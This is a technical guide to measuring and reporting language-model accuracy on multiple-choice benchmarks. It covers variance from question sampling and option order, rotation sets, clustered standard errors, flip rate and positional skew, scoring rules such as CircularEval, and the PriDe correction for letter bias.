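Evaluators often use a benchmark as a sample of a larger pool of questions, for example to judge how well a model knows medicine in general. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, calls accuracy over such a pool "generalized accuracy". When suitable questions are plentiful, the best way to estimate generalized accuracy is to ask as many of them as possible, once each, with a balanced key.

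In *SciHorizon-Gene*, Huang and colleagues had more than 540,000 questions to draw on but used their 9,010 calls per model on only 2,710 of them. With the example values of B and W, that design has a standard error of about 0.79 points. Asking 9,010 different questions once each, with a balanced key, would reduce it to about 0.48.

Zhou and colleagues point out that one answer per question already gives a valid confidence interval for generalized accuracy, because the spread between questions contains both B and W. Repeats are necessary only to separate B from W. *Position* (2025), which is about rephrased rather than reordered questions, instead recommends at least three versions of each question and then as many questions as the budget allows, arguing that an accurate confidence interval needs several versions.

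### More orderings for a fixed benchmark

Sometimes the evaluator wants to measure accuracy on the benchmark itself, as when a developer reports a score on MMLU. NIST calls this "benchmark accuracy". If the evaluator asks every question, the choice of questions adds no error, so the B term disappears and the variance is W/(nm).

For a benchmark of N questions of which the evaluator asks a random n, the formula becomes

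variance = (1 − n/N) · B/n + W/(nm)

On a benchmark of 2,000 questions, asking 500 of them in four random orderings gives a standard error of 1.60 points, while asking all 2,000 once takes the same number of calls and gives a standard error of 0.55 points. It is therefore best to ask every question once before adding orderings.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) tested a similar rule on MMLU, varying prompt wordings instead of orderings. The method used a pilot of 30 questions to allocate the remaining calls, first to the other 170 available questions and then to additional wordings. At larger budgets, its error was about half that of asking every question with one wording. Sending each prompt three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of the pilot-guided method.

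Extra orderings help more on smaller benchmarks. If W is 0.06, asking all of MMLU in one random ordering leaves a standard error of 0.21 points. On GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 questions, the standard error is 1.74 points, and four random orderings halve it to 0.87. Balancing is more valuable here than for estimating general ability. A rotation set can remove most of the remaining error if the position of the correct option is its main cause, and full permutation removes all of it if the model's answers are not random.

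A difference in accuracy between two models can be clear on a fixed benchmark but uncertain for the larger pool of questions it represents. NIST found this for some pairs of models on GPQA-Diamond, so a report should state whether its error bars describe accuracy on the benchmark or on the larger pool.

### When new questions are expensive

Writing good questions can cost far more than asking them. Suppose that obtaining one new question costs as much as w calls. A budget of C calls then pays for n = C/(w + m) questions in m orderings each, and for a large pool the variance is

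(B + W/m) · (w + m) / C = (Bw + W + Bm + wW/m) / C

Only the last two terms in the brackets depend on m. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at Bm = wW/m, so the best number of random orderings is

m = √(wW/B)

Zhou and colleagues derive the same rule for repeated runs. With B = 0.15 and W = 0.06, it gives these values:

| Cost of a new question, in calls (w) | Best number of orderings |
|---|---|
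| 10 | 2 |
| 40 | 4 |
| 360 | 12 |
| 1,440 | 24 |

When w is below 5, one ordering is best. The standard error changes very little near the optimum, so the evaluator only needs a rough value of w. Even if a question costs as much as 1,440 calls, using four orderings instead of 24 raises the standard error by only 3% for the same total budget. A rotation set, which has four orderings, is therefore a sensible choice for almost any expensive four-option test.

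### The cost of each set of orderings

The next table lists the calls that one model needs for 1,000 four-option questions. The standard errors again use B = 0.15 and W = 0.06.

| Orderings of each question | Calls | Standard error, large pool | Standard error, fixed benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1,000 | 1.45 | 0.77 |
| Original and reversal | 2,000 | 1.34 | 0.55 |
| Rotation set | 4,000 | 1.28 | 0.39 |
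| Pair-balanced set | 12,000 | 1.24 | 0.22 |
| Full permutation | 24,000 | 1.22 | 0 |

The middle three rows give the errors for the same number of random orderings, which are probably somewhat higher than the errors for balanced sets. The last row assumes that the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt.

Full permutation is a poor way to improve an estimate of general ability. Asking 24,000 different questions once each would take the same number of calls and give a standard error of 0.30 points instead of 1.22. PriDe, the correction method of Zheng and colleagues, reorders only a few of the questions, so it needs only slightly more calls than the first row.

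### Detecting a position bias

To find out whether a model does better when the correct option is at A than at D, an evaluator should ask the same questions with the correct option in each position. Hard questions lower both scores equally, so the difference between the scores comes only from questions whose result changes.

Let δ be the gap in accuracy that the evaluator wants to detect and V the variance of the difference on a single question. Miller's paired sample-size formula, for an 80% chance of detecting the gap with a 5% false-positive rate, is

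n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · V / δ²

On each question the difference is +1, 0 or −1. If it is nonzero on a share d of the questions, its variance V is d − δ². For a gap δ of 2 points and d = 10%, V is 0.0996 and n is about 1,950 questions, each asked twice. Here the model gets 6% of the questions right only when the correct option is at A, and 4% only when it is at D.

If the evaluator uses different questions for the two positions, the variances of the two separate scores add up. At 70% accuracy V is about 0.42, so the test needs about 8,200 questions per position. The total is about 16,500 calls, compared with 3,900 when reusing questions. The same formula gives the numbers for other gaps:

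| Gap to detect | Same questions, 5% change | Same questions, 10% change | Same questions, 20% change | Separate questions, per position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3,900 | 7,800 | 15,700 | 33,000 |
| 2 points | 970 | 1,950 | 3,900 | 8,200 |
| 5 points | 150 | 310 | 620 | 1,300 |

Random answers make the task harder because they change the result on some questions regardless of position. GPT-6 Luna gave a different answer to 16.8% of repeated prompts in one experiment, so for a model like it, the last "same questions" column may be the realistic one.

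A low flip rate can make the test unnecessary. Ok and colleagues prove that the placement range cannot exceed the flip rate over the rotation set. If only 1% of a benchmark's questions flip, no two placements of the correct options can differ by 2 points. They also show that the flip rate is at most K times the error rate, so a model that gets 99.5% of four-option questions right over the rotations flips on at most 2% of them.

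Four positions give six possible pairs to compare, so the evaluator should choose one pair in advance, such as first and last, or use a stricter significance level. Detecting a difference in position bias between two halves of a test takes about four times as many questions as detecting a bias of the same size in the whole test.

### The same orderings for every model

Comparisons between models also gain from reusing questions, because models tend to find the same questions hard. If models A and B both answer n questions in the same m orderings, the variance of the difference between their scores is

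[D + (W_A + W_B − 2C) / m] / n

D is the variance of the difference between the two models' p_i, and it is small when the same questions are hard for both. C is the covariance of their within-question errors, and it is positive when an ordering that lowers one model's score on a question tends to lower the other's.

Suppose both models have B = 0.15 and W = 0.06, and their p_i have a correlation of 0.8. Then D is 0.06. With C = 0 and 500 questions, the standard error of the difference falls from 1.90 points with one ordering to 1.34 with four, a 29% reduction, compared with 11% for a single model's score. Asking 2,000 questions once would lower it further, to 0.95 points, but extra orderings are much more useful when new questions are unavailable.

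Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that across many benchmarks and pairs of models, the variation from rerunning a model usually exceeded the variation between questions in a paired comparison. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a typical pair of models had to differ by about 11 points for the gap to be significant in an unpaired test. Pairing reduced this to 8 points, and averaging over repeated answers as well reduced it to between 2 and 4. Which source of variation is larger depends on temperature. On CRUXEval, another coding benchmark, variation between questions was larger at a temperature of 0.2.

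Giving both models the same orderings improves precision only if C is positive. In the example above, with one ordering, C = 0.02 lowers the standard error from 1.90 to 1.67 points. Two models with opposite position biases could have C = −0.02, which raises it to 2.10. A rotation set removes the part of this problem caused by the position of the correct option. Even with opposite biases, using the same orderings is usually better, because neither model gets an easier version of the test and the evaluator can compare answers prompt by prompt.

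### Clustered standard errors

Four answers to the same question are not independent observations. In the running example, an analyst who pools 2,000 answers to 500 questions as if they were independent gets a standard error of 1.02 points. The correct value is 1.82 points for a large pool of questions and 0.55 for the fixed set of 500. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern with five runs per problem, where pooled intervals were about half the correct width for new problems and twice the correct width for the fixed set.

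For a large pool of questions, the analyst can average the answers to each question and divide the standard deviation of these n averages by √n. This gives a standard error clustered by question, which works for both random and balanced orderings.

Questions can themselves come in clusters, for example when several refer to the same passage. Miller's formula adds the products of the deviations of every two questions in a cluster:

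SE² = (1/n²) · Σ_c Σ_i Σ_j (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄)

s_ic is the average score on question i in cluster c, and s̄ is the overall mean. If questions in a cluster are unrelated, the extra products average out to zero. On DROP, a reading test with 588 clusters, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10.

The number of independent sources can matter more than the number of questions. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this with GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of each school mathematics problem from a template. The standard deviation of a small model's score between samples was 2.7 points when the 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they were ten variants from each of ten templates.

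Clustered methods need enough clusters to work. Qiu calculated 95% confidence intervals by resampling whole templates, but with only ten templates, these intervals contained the true score only 85% of the time. Intervals widened by an amount estimated from other templates contained it 93% to 98% of the time on the tests concentrated on fewer templates. An evaluator with few passages and many questions per passage should estimate the clustering from earlier data where possible.

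Analysts can use a free Python library for these methods, described in *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026). It resamples whole clusters, calculates sample sizes, and includes McNemar's test, the standard significance test for the paired design, which compares how many questions changed in each direction.

### A pilot to estimate B and W

A pilot need only ask a few hundred random questions in two random orderings each. The chance that the model answers question i correctly in one ordering and incorrectly in the other is 2p_i(1 − p_i), so W is half the share of questions where this happens. B is then μ(1 − μ) − W. For example, if accuracy is 70% and correctness changes on 12% of the questions, W is 0.06 and B is 0.21 − 0.06 = 0.15.

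With m orderings per question, Zhou and colleagues' estimators use all the answers:

W = average over questions of m/(m − 1) · p̂_i(1 − p̂_i)

B = variance of p̂_i − W/m

Here p̂_i is the share of correct answers to question i. Both methods assume random orderings. Rotations spread the correct option over the positions more evenly than random orderings do, so a pilot that used rotations would overstate W and understate B.

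A rough estimate of W is enough to choose m. With 300 questions and a 12% rate of change, sampling error leaves W between about 0.04 and 0.08. If a new question costs as much as 40 calls, the best number of orderings is between 3 and 5, and the evaluator would choose a rotation set at either end of that range.

Separating B from W requires asking each question more than once. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes this point about benchmarks graded by language models and uses three runs for that reason. Repeating some prompts without reordering also separates the two parts of W, randomness and order. If correctness changes on 4% of questions when the prompt stays the same, randomness contributes 0.02 of the 0.06 and order the remaining 0.04. A rotation set can remove part of the 0.04, but only more calls reduce the 0.02.

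Setting the temperature to zero does not reliably remove randomness. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran reasoning methods 30 times per task and found that scores varied about as much at a temperature of zero as at 0.7. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to gain precision, because doing so can turn variation within questions into variation between them. In his example, a model's chances of answering true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 1. At a temperature of zero, the model is always right on half the questions and always wrong on the rest, which triples B from 1/12 to 1/4.

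When a service provides the probabilities of the answer letters, Miller suggests scoring each question by the probability of the correct letter. In the same example, this reduces the variance of a single call from 1/4 to 1/12. However, the result is an average probability rather than an accuracy, and reordering the options can still change it.

Earlier evaluations can sometimes replace the pilot. Qiu used ten randomly chosen entries from the public results of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, to predict how much the scores of 119 other systems would vary if the tasks came from fewer projects. In most designs, the prediction was within 3% of the median measured value. Individual systems differed more widely, so a team should estimate its own model's variances again once it has the results.

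### Prompt caching

Prompts that differ only in the order of their options often share most of their text. With prompt caching, a provider stores its computations for the beginning of a prompt and charges less when another prompt begins the same way. The instructions, example questions and question text should therefore come before the options, since the provider has to process everything after the first difference again. All orderings of a question should also be sent close together, because stored computations expire.

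Caching saves the most when each question has its own long text. Suppose the text before the options has 2,000 tokens, the options have 100, and cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price. The first ordering costs as much as 2,100 normal tokens, and each further ordering costs as much as 300. A rotation set of four then costs as much as 3,000 normal tokens instead of 8,400, not counting the model's answers.

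Caching also changes the best number of orderings. If each further ordering of a question costs 1 unit, the first costs 7, so a new question costs an extra w = 6 even if nobody has to write it. In the running example, two orderings are better than one whenever w exceeds 5, as it does here. Extra orderings gain no such advantage when a short question sits in a long standard prompt, because the provider can reuse the standard part for new questions too.

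Response caching, by contrast, can spoil a measurement. It returns a stored answer to an identical prompt, so a model would appear perfectly consistent across repeats. Zhou and colleagues note that caching by a provider would violate their assumption that runs are independent. An evaluator should turn off any response cache in the testing software before repeating prompts.

### Sampling from a factorial too large to run

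An evaluator may want to vary the language, the instructions and the type of label as well as the option order. A full factorial design, which runs every combination, quickly becomes too large to run.

These other features need attention because an evaluator usually chooses one version for the whole test. If P is the variance in average accuracy between wordings and the evaluator uses v of them for all questions, the variance of the score is

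B/n + W/(nm) + P/v

The last term does not shrink as n grows. If accuracy varies across wordings with a standard deviation of 1 point, a test that uses one wording estimates the average accuracy over all such wordings with a standard error of at least 1 point, even with a million questions.

Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave language models the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire with 62 statements. Their design had 134,400 possible combinations of factors, including 14 languages, five wordings of the instructions, four types of label and four arrangements of the options. Running every combination would have taken over 8.3 million calls for each model and condition. They ran 300 combinations instead, for a total of 18,600 calls.

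They chose the 300 by *Latin hypercube sampling*, which spreads a sample evenly over the levels of every factor. For factors like these, an evaluator can write a list of 300 entries for each factor, with every level appearing equally often, and shuffle each list separately. The first entries of all the lists form the first combination, the second entries form the second, and so on. In the study, each language appeared about 21 times, each wording about 60 times and each arrangement about 75 times.

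Varying the arrangement of the options was important. In the standard order, a model that always chose the first option would score 4.36 on a social scale from −10 to 10 and look clearly authoritarian. Its average score over the four arrangements would be zero.

A sample like this works well for estimating averages and the separate effect of each factor, but Debevc and colleagues warn that it cannot identify every interaction. The 14 languages and four arrangements alone form 56 pairs, leaving about five runs per pair. An evaluator who cares about a specific interaction should fully cross the two factors involved and sample only the rest.

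An evaluator who wants only the main effects can use a smaller sample. *TCARD* (2026) studied 15 optional prompt instructions, with exactly three included in each prompt. It used a nearly balanced design to test 21 of the 455 possible prompts on the same 200 mathematics problems. Each instruction appeared in only about four of the prompts, so the estimate of its effect depends heavily on which other instructions appeared with it.

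A full factorial design may add little precision even when it is affordable. In a safety test that used language models as judges, Messing projected that using three prompts and three judges would reduce the standard error by 49% at nine times the original cost. A full factorial with five prompts, three judges and eight repeats would reduce it by only a further 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

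The evaluator can spread the sampled combinations over the questions instead of running the whole test under each one. With 3,000 questions and 300 combinations, each combination gets ten random questions, and the test still takes one call per question. The evaluator should balance the positions of the correct options separately, since sampling combinations does not guarantee that correct answers appear equally often in each position. This design estimates average accuracy over all the prompts well, but ten questions per combination are far too few to show which combination is best.

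## Scoring repeated answers and reporting the remaining bias

A rotation set produces four answers to each four-option question, and the score depends on how the evaluator combines them. *MMBench* (Liu, Duan et al., 2023), a benchmark of about 3,000 questions on images, gives the example of a question asking how many apples are in a picture. The model chooses "4", the correct answer, in three rotations and "1" in the other. The question scores 0.75 by mean accuracy, 1 by majority vote, and 0 by a strict rule that requires all four answers to be correct.

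### Mean accuracy, majority votes and the strict rule

The three rules treat other patterns of answers differently too:

| Answers over four rotations | Mean accuracy | Majority vote | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in all four | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right in three | 0.75 | 1 | 0 |
| Right in two, with two different wrong options | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Right in two, with the same wrong option twice | 0.5 | tie | 0 |
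| A every time | 0.25 | four-way tie | 0 |

Mean accuracy measures how often a model answers correctly when asked each question once, with the correct option equally likely to be in any position. Most people use models this way, so mean accuracy is usually the best main score.

A majority vote scores a different system, one that asks the model several times and combines the answers. Liusie, Fathullah and Gales (2024) did something similar in *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing*, averaging models' probabilities over all 24 orderings. On the RACE++ reading test, this raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 61.2% to 68.3%. FlanT5-3B, which was much less sensitive to order, improved only from 86.7% to 87.3%. The combined scores therefore understate the gap between the two models for anyone who asks only once.

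Adding votes does not always raise accuracy. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli, 2026) compared voting rules for two Gemini models over 26 combinations of model, dataset and type of reordering. Average accuracy was 62.9% with one call, 64.8% with a vote over three orderings and 64.0% with a vote over six.

The strict rule mixes how often a model is right with how stable its answers are. Suppose one model gets the same 75% of questions right in every rotation and the rest wrong in every rotation, while another gets every question right in exactly three of four rotations. Both have a mean accuracy of 75%. The strict rule gives them 75% and 0%, and a majority vote gives them 75% and 100%.

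Scores with the same name can use different rules. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) computes "consistent accuracy" by majority vote over 24 orderings for four-option questions, but by a strict rule for comparisons between two answers.

### CircularEval

Liu and colleagues introduced the strict rule for rotations, which they called CircularEval, to reduce the credit that models get from guessing and from favouring a letter. A model that guesses independently in each rotation passes a four-option question with probability (1/4)⁴, or 1/256. The probability is 1/27 with three options and 1/4 with two, and *MMBench* contains questions of all three kinds.

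These chance levels apply only if the model guesses afresh in every rotation. A model that doesn't know the answer may instead choose the same option every time, wherever it appears. If it picks that option at random for each question, it passes a quarter of the four-option questions. The strict rule therefore removes credit for guesses that change between rotations but not for consistent ones.

The table compares scores from one call per question with CircularEval scores on the public part of *MMBench*:

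| Model | One call | CircularEval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 85.1% | 74.3% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 85.1% | 76.4% |
| CogVLM-Chat-17B | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-13B | 75.8% | 67.2% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 73.7% | 62.5% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 72.2% | 63.5% |
| OpenFlamingo v2 | 36.7% | 2.6% |

OpenFlamingo's score falls almost to zero, which suggests that most of its correct answers depended on the order of the options. Liu and colleagues also count it as an advantage that CircularEval widens the gaps between models, for example from 2.1 to 4.7 points between the two LLaVA models. But a wider gap may reflect a difference in stability rather than knowledge. CogVLM-Chat leads mPLUG-Owl2 by 5.8 points when each question is asked once and trails it by 1.1 under CircularEval.

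The strict rule also gets harsher as the number of options grows. A model with an independent 90% chance of being right in each rotation would pass 81% of two-option questions, 66% of four-option questions and 48% of seven-option questions. *MangaUB* (2024), a benchmark on understanding manga, has tasks with up to seven options and therefore adds a majority vote for questions with more than four. The correct answer must get more votes than any other option. With four options, independent random guesses would meet this requirement 19% of the time, compared with 25% if the evaluator breaks ties at random.

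Under the strict rule, a model fails a question if it refuses or gives an unreadable answer even once. GPT-4V refused to answer in 1.8% of *MMBench* calls, mostly when asked to identify a celebrity. Liu and colleagues estimate that answering all those questions correctly would raise its score on the hidden part of the benchmark from 74.3% to at most 76.2%.

CircularEval can save calls by stopping at the first wrong answer. A model that guesses at random then needs an average of only 1.33 calls per four-option question. But stopping early leaves out data needed to calculate the other scores and measure position bias, so it makes sense only if the evaluator needs just the strict score.

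In *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) call the mean over rotations "soft-circular" scoring and the strict rule "hard-circular" scoring. They found that both gave broadly the same model ranking as a single call, and mostly used single calls to save money. Single calls are reasonable for a rough ranking, but the CogVLM-Chat example shows that they can fail when models differ in stability.

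Soft-circular scoring treats each rotation as a separate question, so a question with four options counts twice as much as one with two. Suppose a model gets a two-option question right in both orders and a four-option question right in one rotation of four. Pooling the six answers gives 50%, while averaging the two questions' scores gives 62.5%. The average over questions is usually the better choice, because a question's importance has little to do with how many options it has.

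An evaluator who only wants to remove the credit for guessing can use chance-adjusted accuracy instead of a strict rule. Cai and colleagues use this measure, which sets random guessing to 0 and a perfect score to 1. With four options, it is (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75, so an accuracy of 75% becomes 66.7%.

### Stable and changing answers

The model's answers across a rotation set divide the questions into three groups: those it always gets right, those on which it always chooses the same wrong option, and those on which its choice changes. The flip rate is the share of questions in the last group, and the strict score is the share in the first.

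Suppose a model answers 1,000 four-option questions in all four rotations. It always gets 700 right, always chooses the same wrong option on 100, and changes its choice on 200. If 35% of its answers to those 200 questions are right, its mean accuracy is

0.70 + 0.20 × 0.35 = 0.77

The strict score is 70%. The seven points between the two scores are the credit for correct answers to questions that flip.

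The division into stable and flipping questions also explains the placement range. A stable question gets the same score wherever its correct option is placed, so only the flipping questions can make accuracy depend on position. If the model gets 45%, 35%, 30% and 30% of the flipping questions right with the correct option at A, B, C and D, its overall accuracies are 79%, 77%, 76% and 76%. The placement range is 3 points, which is the 15-point range on the flipping questions multiplied by their share of all questions, 0.20.

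### Flip rate and positional skew

Many studies measure position bias by how unevenly a model's answers are spread across the option letters. Ok and colleagues prove that, with balanced orderings, this unevenness exactly equals the flip rate multiplied by the *positional skew*, which is the unevenness among the answers to flipping questions alone. Researchers can compute both quantities without knowing the correct answers.

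The proof starts with stable questions, where the model chooses the same option in all four rotations. If a model always chooses "heat" on the radiator question, its answers are A, B, C and D, because "heat" appears once in each position. Every stable question therefore adds one answer to each letter's count, whether the model is right or wrong.

Let F be the flip rate, g_r the share of the flipping questions' answers that fall on letter r, and f_r the share of all answers that fall on r. Stable questions make up 1 − F of the total and spread their answers evenly over the K letters, so

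f_r = (1 − F) · (1/K) + F · g_r

Subtracting 1/K from both sides gives

f_r − 1/K = F · (g_r − 1/K)

Each letter's deviation from an even share is thus F times its deviation among the flipping questions. The standard deviation across letters shrinks by the same factor:

SD(f) = F · SD(g)

SD(g) is the positional skew.

In the example with 1,000 questions, suppose the answers to the 200 flipping questions fall 40%, 25%, 20% and 15% on A, B, C and D. These shares differ from 25% by +15, 0, −5 and −10 points, so the skew is

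√((0.15² + 0 + 0.05² + 0.10²) / 4) = 0.094

The product is 0.20 × 0.094 = 0.019. Counting all 4,000 answers gives the same result. The 800 stable questions contribute 800 answers to each letter, and the flipping questions add 320, 200, 160 and 120. The totals are 1,120, 1,000, 960 and 920, or 28%, 25%, 24% and 23%. These shares have a standard deviation of 0.019.

A second model might flip on half as many questions but have twice the skew:

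| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 20% | 10% |
| Flipping questions' answers at A, B, C, D | 40%, 25%, 20%, 15% | 55%, 25%, 15%, 5% |
| Positional skew | 0.094 | 0.187 |
| All answers at A, B, C, D | 28%, 25%, 24%, 23% | 28%, 25%, 24%, 23% |
| Standard deviation of all answers | 0.019 | 0.019 |

The overall shares are identical, although reordering changes the first model's answer on twice as many questions. Ok and colleagues found nearly the same overall unevenness in Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, and Llama-3.2-3B on LogiQA, a test of logic, although one had a high flip rate and low skew and the other had the reverse.

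The overall unevenness can also be close to zero even when many answers change. GPT-6 Luna's unevenness was 0.004 over the four rotations of 535 MMLU questions, but its answer changed on 34.2% of them. The changing answers were spread almost evenly over the letters.

The equation holds for every position-balanced set of orderings, including full permutation. It can fail for other sets because a stable question may contribute more answers to one letter than to another. Ok and colleagues found that with four random orderings per question, the overall unevenness typically differed from the product by about a sixth.

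The placement range can differ even when skew is the same. Suppose a model answering one question switches between two of the options, always choosing whichever is at A or C. If one of those two options is correct, the model is right when the correct option is at A or C and wrong when it is at B or D. If neither is correct, the model is always wrong. The flip rate and skew are the same in both cases, but the placement range for this question is 100 points in the first case and zero in the second. Skew and placement range usually rise and fall together, but an evaluator with an answer key should report both.

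### What the flip rate and skew depend on

The flip rate can be at most K times the error rate. A model that answers N questions in K rotations gives N × K × (1 − accuracy) wrong answers, and every question whose answer flips accounts for at least one of them, because only one option is correct. With four options (K = 4), this limit is below 100% only when accuracy is above 75%. A low flip rate on an easy benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model is insensitive to order.

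Ok and colleagues measured the flip rate and the skew for 41 open models on up to 12 benchmarks. The flip rate fell steadily as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.95, compared with −0.33 for the skew. This is partly because high accuracy limits how large the flip rate can be. But among the four-option results with accuracy of 75% or less, where any flip rate is possible, the correlation was still −0.88.

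Flips were most common on questions where the model's two leading options had similar probabilities in the original order. When Ok and colleagues compared a flipping question with a stable one from the same model and benchmark, the flipping question had the smaller gap between those two probabilities about 85% of the time. The pattern was weaker but still clear, at 76%, among questions that the model got wrong in every rotation.

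The skew depends more on the model's preference for particular letters or the positions they mark. Ok and colleagues estimated this preference from 5% of the questions and measured the skew on the rest. Models with stronger letter preferences had larger skews, even after they adjusted for accuracy, and the changing answers mostly matched the preferred letters. As a check, they assigned the estimated preferences to the wrong letters, and the match disappeared.

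A high flip rate means that single answers are unreliable, even if the model favours no letter overall. When the skew is high, the answers that change favour particular letters. Correcting for letter preference can reduce this skew, but it may not make individual answers much more stable.

A model can choose the same wrong option every time, so a low flip rate does not mean that its answers are right. The evaluator should calculate the flip rate before taking any vote. A vote over a fixed set of orderings gives one answer per question, so its flip rate is always zero, even for a model that guesses.

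### Running the same ordering twice

The open models in these experiments gave repeatable answers because Ok and colleagues always took the most probable letter or token. Randomness can also change a reasoning model's answer, and setting the temperature to zero may not be possible. Paruchuri and colleagues had to omit this setting for Anthropic and OpenAI reasoning models, which do not accept it.

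Random changes can look like a large order effect. Suppose a model chooses one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, whatever the order of the options. Two calls disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. Over four rotations, the answer changes at least once with probability 1 − 0.9⁴ − 0.1⁴, or 34%. An evaluator who ran only the rotations, without repeating any order, would attribute all of these changes to order.

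Repeating the same ordering shows how often answers change without reordering, but the comparison has to use the same number of calls for each. When Ok and colleagues compared two calls at a time, reordering changed only 4.2 percentage points more of GPT-6 Luna's answers than repetition did. The model's flip rate of 34.2% over four rotations would suggest a larger order effect.

Repeating only the original ordering can still mislead, because a model may be more random in some orderings than in others. Suppose a model chooses between two contents with probabilities of 90% and 10% in ordering s, and 60% and 40% in ordering t. Two calls give different answers 18% of the time when both use s, 48% when both use t, and 42% when one uses each. Subtracting the same-ordering rate from the 42% gives an apparent order effect of 24 points if the evaluator repeats only s, but −6 points if the evaluator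 repeats only t.

The solution is to repeat both orderings and average. Let q_s(i) and q_t(i) be the probabilities that the model chooses content i in the two orderings. If the calls are independent, then

disagreement between s and t − average disagreement on repeats = ½ · Σ (q_s(i) − q_t(i))²

The result is zero if the two orderings give the same probabilities and positive otherwise. In the example, it is 42 − 33 = 9 points. The evaluator does not need to repeat every ordering of every question. With four rotations and 1,000 questions, the evaluator can repeat each rotation on a different random set of 250 questions, which raises the total from 4,000 calls to 5,000.

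Paruchuri and colleagues used a control that required more model calls in Facet-Probe, their audit of 18 models that read both text and images. They tested each question in six orderings and counted a flip if the content of the chosen answer changed at least once. For two Gemini models, they also ran the original ordering six times and subtracted the flip rate of those repeats, so both rates were based on six calls per question.

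At temperature zero, about 51% to 75% of the Gemini models' flip rate on MMLU-Pro exceeded what repetition produced. Order therefore seems to account for at least half of the flips, but a quarter or more would probably have occurred anyway.

At higher temperatures, the difference in flip rate between reordering and repetition shrank from about 5 points to 2 on multiple-choice questions. This doesn't necessarily mean that order mattered less, because once randomness makes a question flip in both sets of calls, an order effect can't add to the count. The difference in accuracy between orderings, adjusted for randomness, shrank much less.

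Flip rates still vary widely among recent models. In Facet-Probe, Paruchuri and colleagues reordered the options and found flip rates of 9% for ChatGPT 5.5, 11% for Gemini-Pro 3.1 and 13% for Claude Opus 4.7. The average over all 18 models was 36%, and the smallest Qwen model reached 79%. These rates include random changes, and the repeat control covered only the two Gemini models, so small differences between the leading models may not reflect option order.

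### What to report

Paruchuri and colleagues found no flip rate in any of the model cards they checked, which are the documents that developers publish with their models. They propose reporting it alongside accuracy. A useful report on a rotated test would include the following, with figures from the first 1,000-question model as examples:

- **Design:** the orderings used, the number of calls per question, and the temperature.
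- **Mean accuracy:** 77%, with a standard error clustered by question.
- **Accuracy by position of the correct option:** 79%, 77%, 76% and 76%, a placement range of 3 points.
- **Stability:** 70% always right, 10% always the same wrong option, and a flip rate of 20% over four rotations.
- **Positional skew:** 0.094, with the flipping questions' answers at 40%, 25%, 20% and 15%.
- **Repeat control:** the disagreement between two calls in the same ordering and between two calls in different orderings.
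- **Any vote or strict score:** the exact rule, its chance level, and how it treats ties, refusals and unreadable answers.

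## Correcting scores from a few fully permuted questions

A rotation set multiplies the number of prompts in a test by the number of options. If a model favours the same letters on every question, an evaluator can measure that preference on a few questions and use it to correct the model's answers to the rest, which are each asked only once. PriDe, the correction method of Zheng and colleagues, does this by estimating the model's *prior*, the probabilities it would give the labels if all the contents were equally good. Each label always marks the same position, so the prior combines label bias and position bias.

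### PriDe step by step

1. Pick a small random share α of the questions, such as 5%, and ask each of them in all K rotations.
2. For each of these questions, average the logarithm of each label's probability over the rotations. Exponentiate the K averages and rescale them to add up to 1. The result is the prior for that question.
3. Average the priors over the questions.
4. Ask every other question once. Divide each label's probability by the average prior for that label, and choose the label with the largest result.

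For the questions in the first step, PriDe averages the probability of each option's content over the rotations and picks the option with the highest average. None of the steps uses the answer key.

The second step works because the contents cancel. As in the earlier calculation for a bias that multiplies odds, let c_i be the probability of content i without bias and b_r the prior for label r. When label r marks content i in rotation s, the observed probability is b_r · c_i / Z_s, where Z_s makes the probabilities in that rotation add up to 1. Over the K rotations, label r marks every content once, so the average logarithm of its probability is

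log b_r + (1/K) · Σ log c_i − (1/K) · Σ log Z_s

The first sum runs over the contents and the second over the rotations. Both are the same for every label, so the labels' averages differ only in log b_r, and rescaling recovers the prior exactly. PriDe averages these logarithms by label, whereas the earlier calculation averaged them by content to recover the c_i.

For example, suppose that contents 1 to 4 have unbiased probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, and that the label A doubles an option's odds. The numbers in brackets show which content each label marks:

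| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation 1 | 0.667 (1) | 0.167 (2) | 0.083 (3) | 0.083 (4) |
| Rotation 2 | 0.222 (4) | 0.444 (1) | 0.222 (2) | 0.111 (3) |
| Rotation 3 | 0.222 (3) | 0.111 (4) | 0.444 (1) | 0.222 (2) |
| Rotation 4 | 0.400 (2) | 0.100 (3) | 0.100 (4) | 0.400 (1) |
| Exponentiated average logarithm | 0.339 | 0.169 | 0.169 | 0.169 |
| Prior | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

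The prior for A is twice that of every other label, as it should be. Suppose the model answers a new question once, with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.10 for A, B, C and D. Dividing each probability by its label's prior gives 1.00, 1.75, 0.75 and 0.50, which rescale to 0.25, 0.44, 0.19 and 0.13. The corrected answer is B instead of A.

A share α of the questions takes K calls each and the rest take one, so the cost relative to a single ordering is

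αK + (1 − α) = 1 + α(K − 1)

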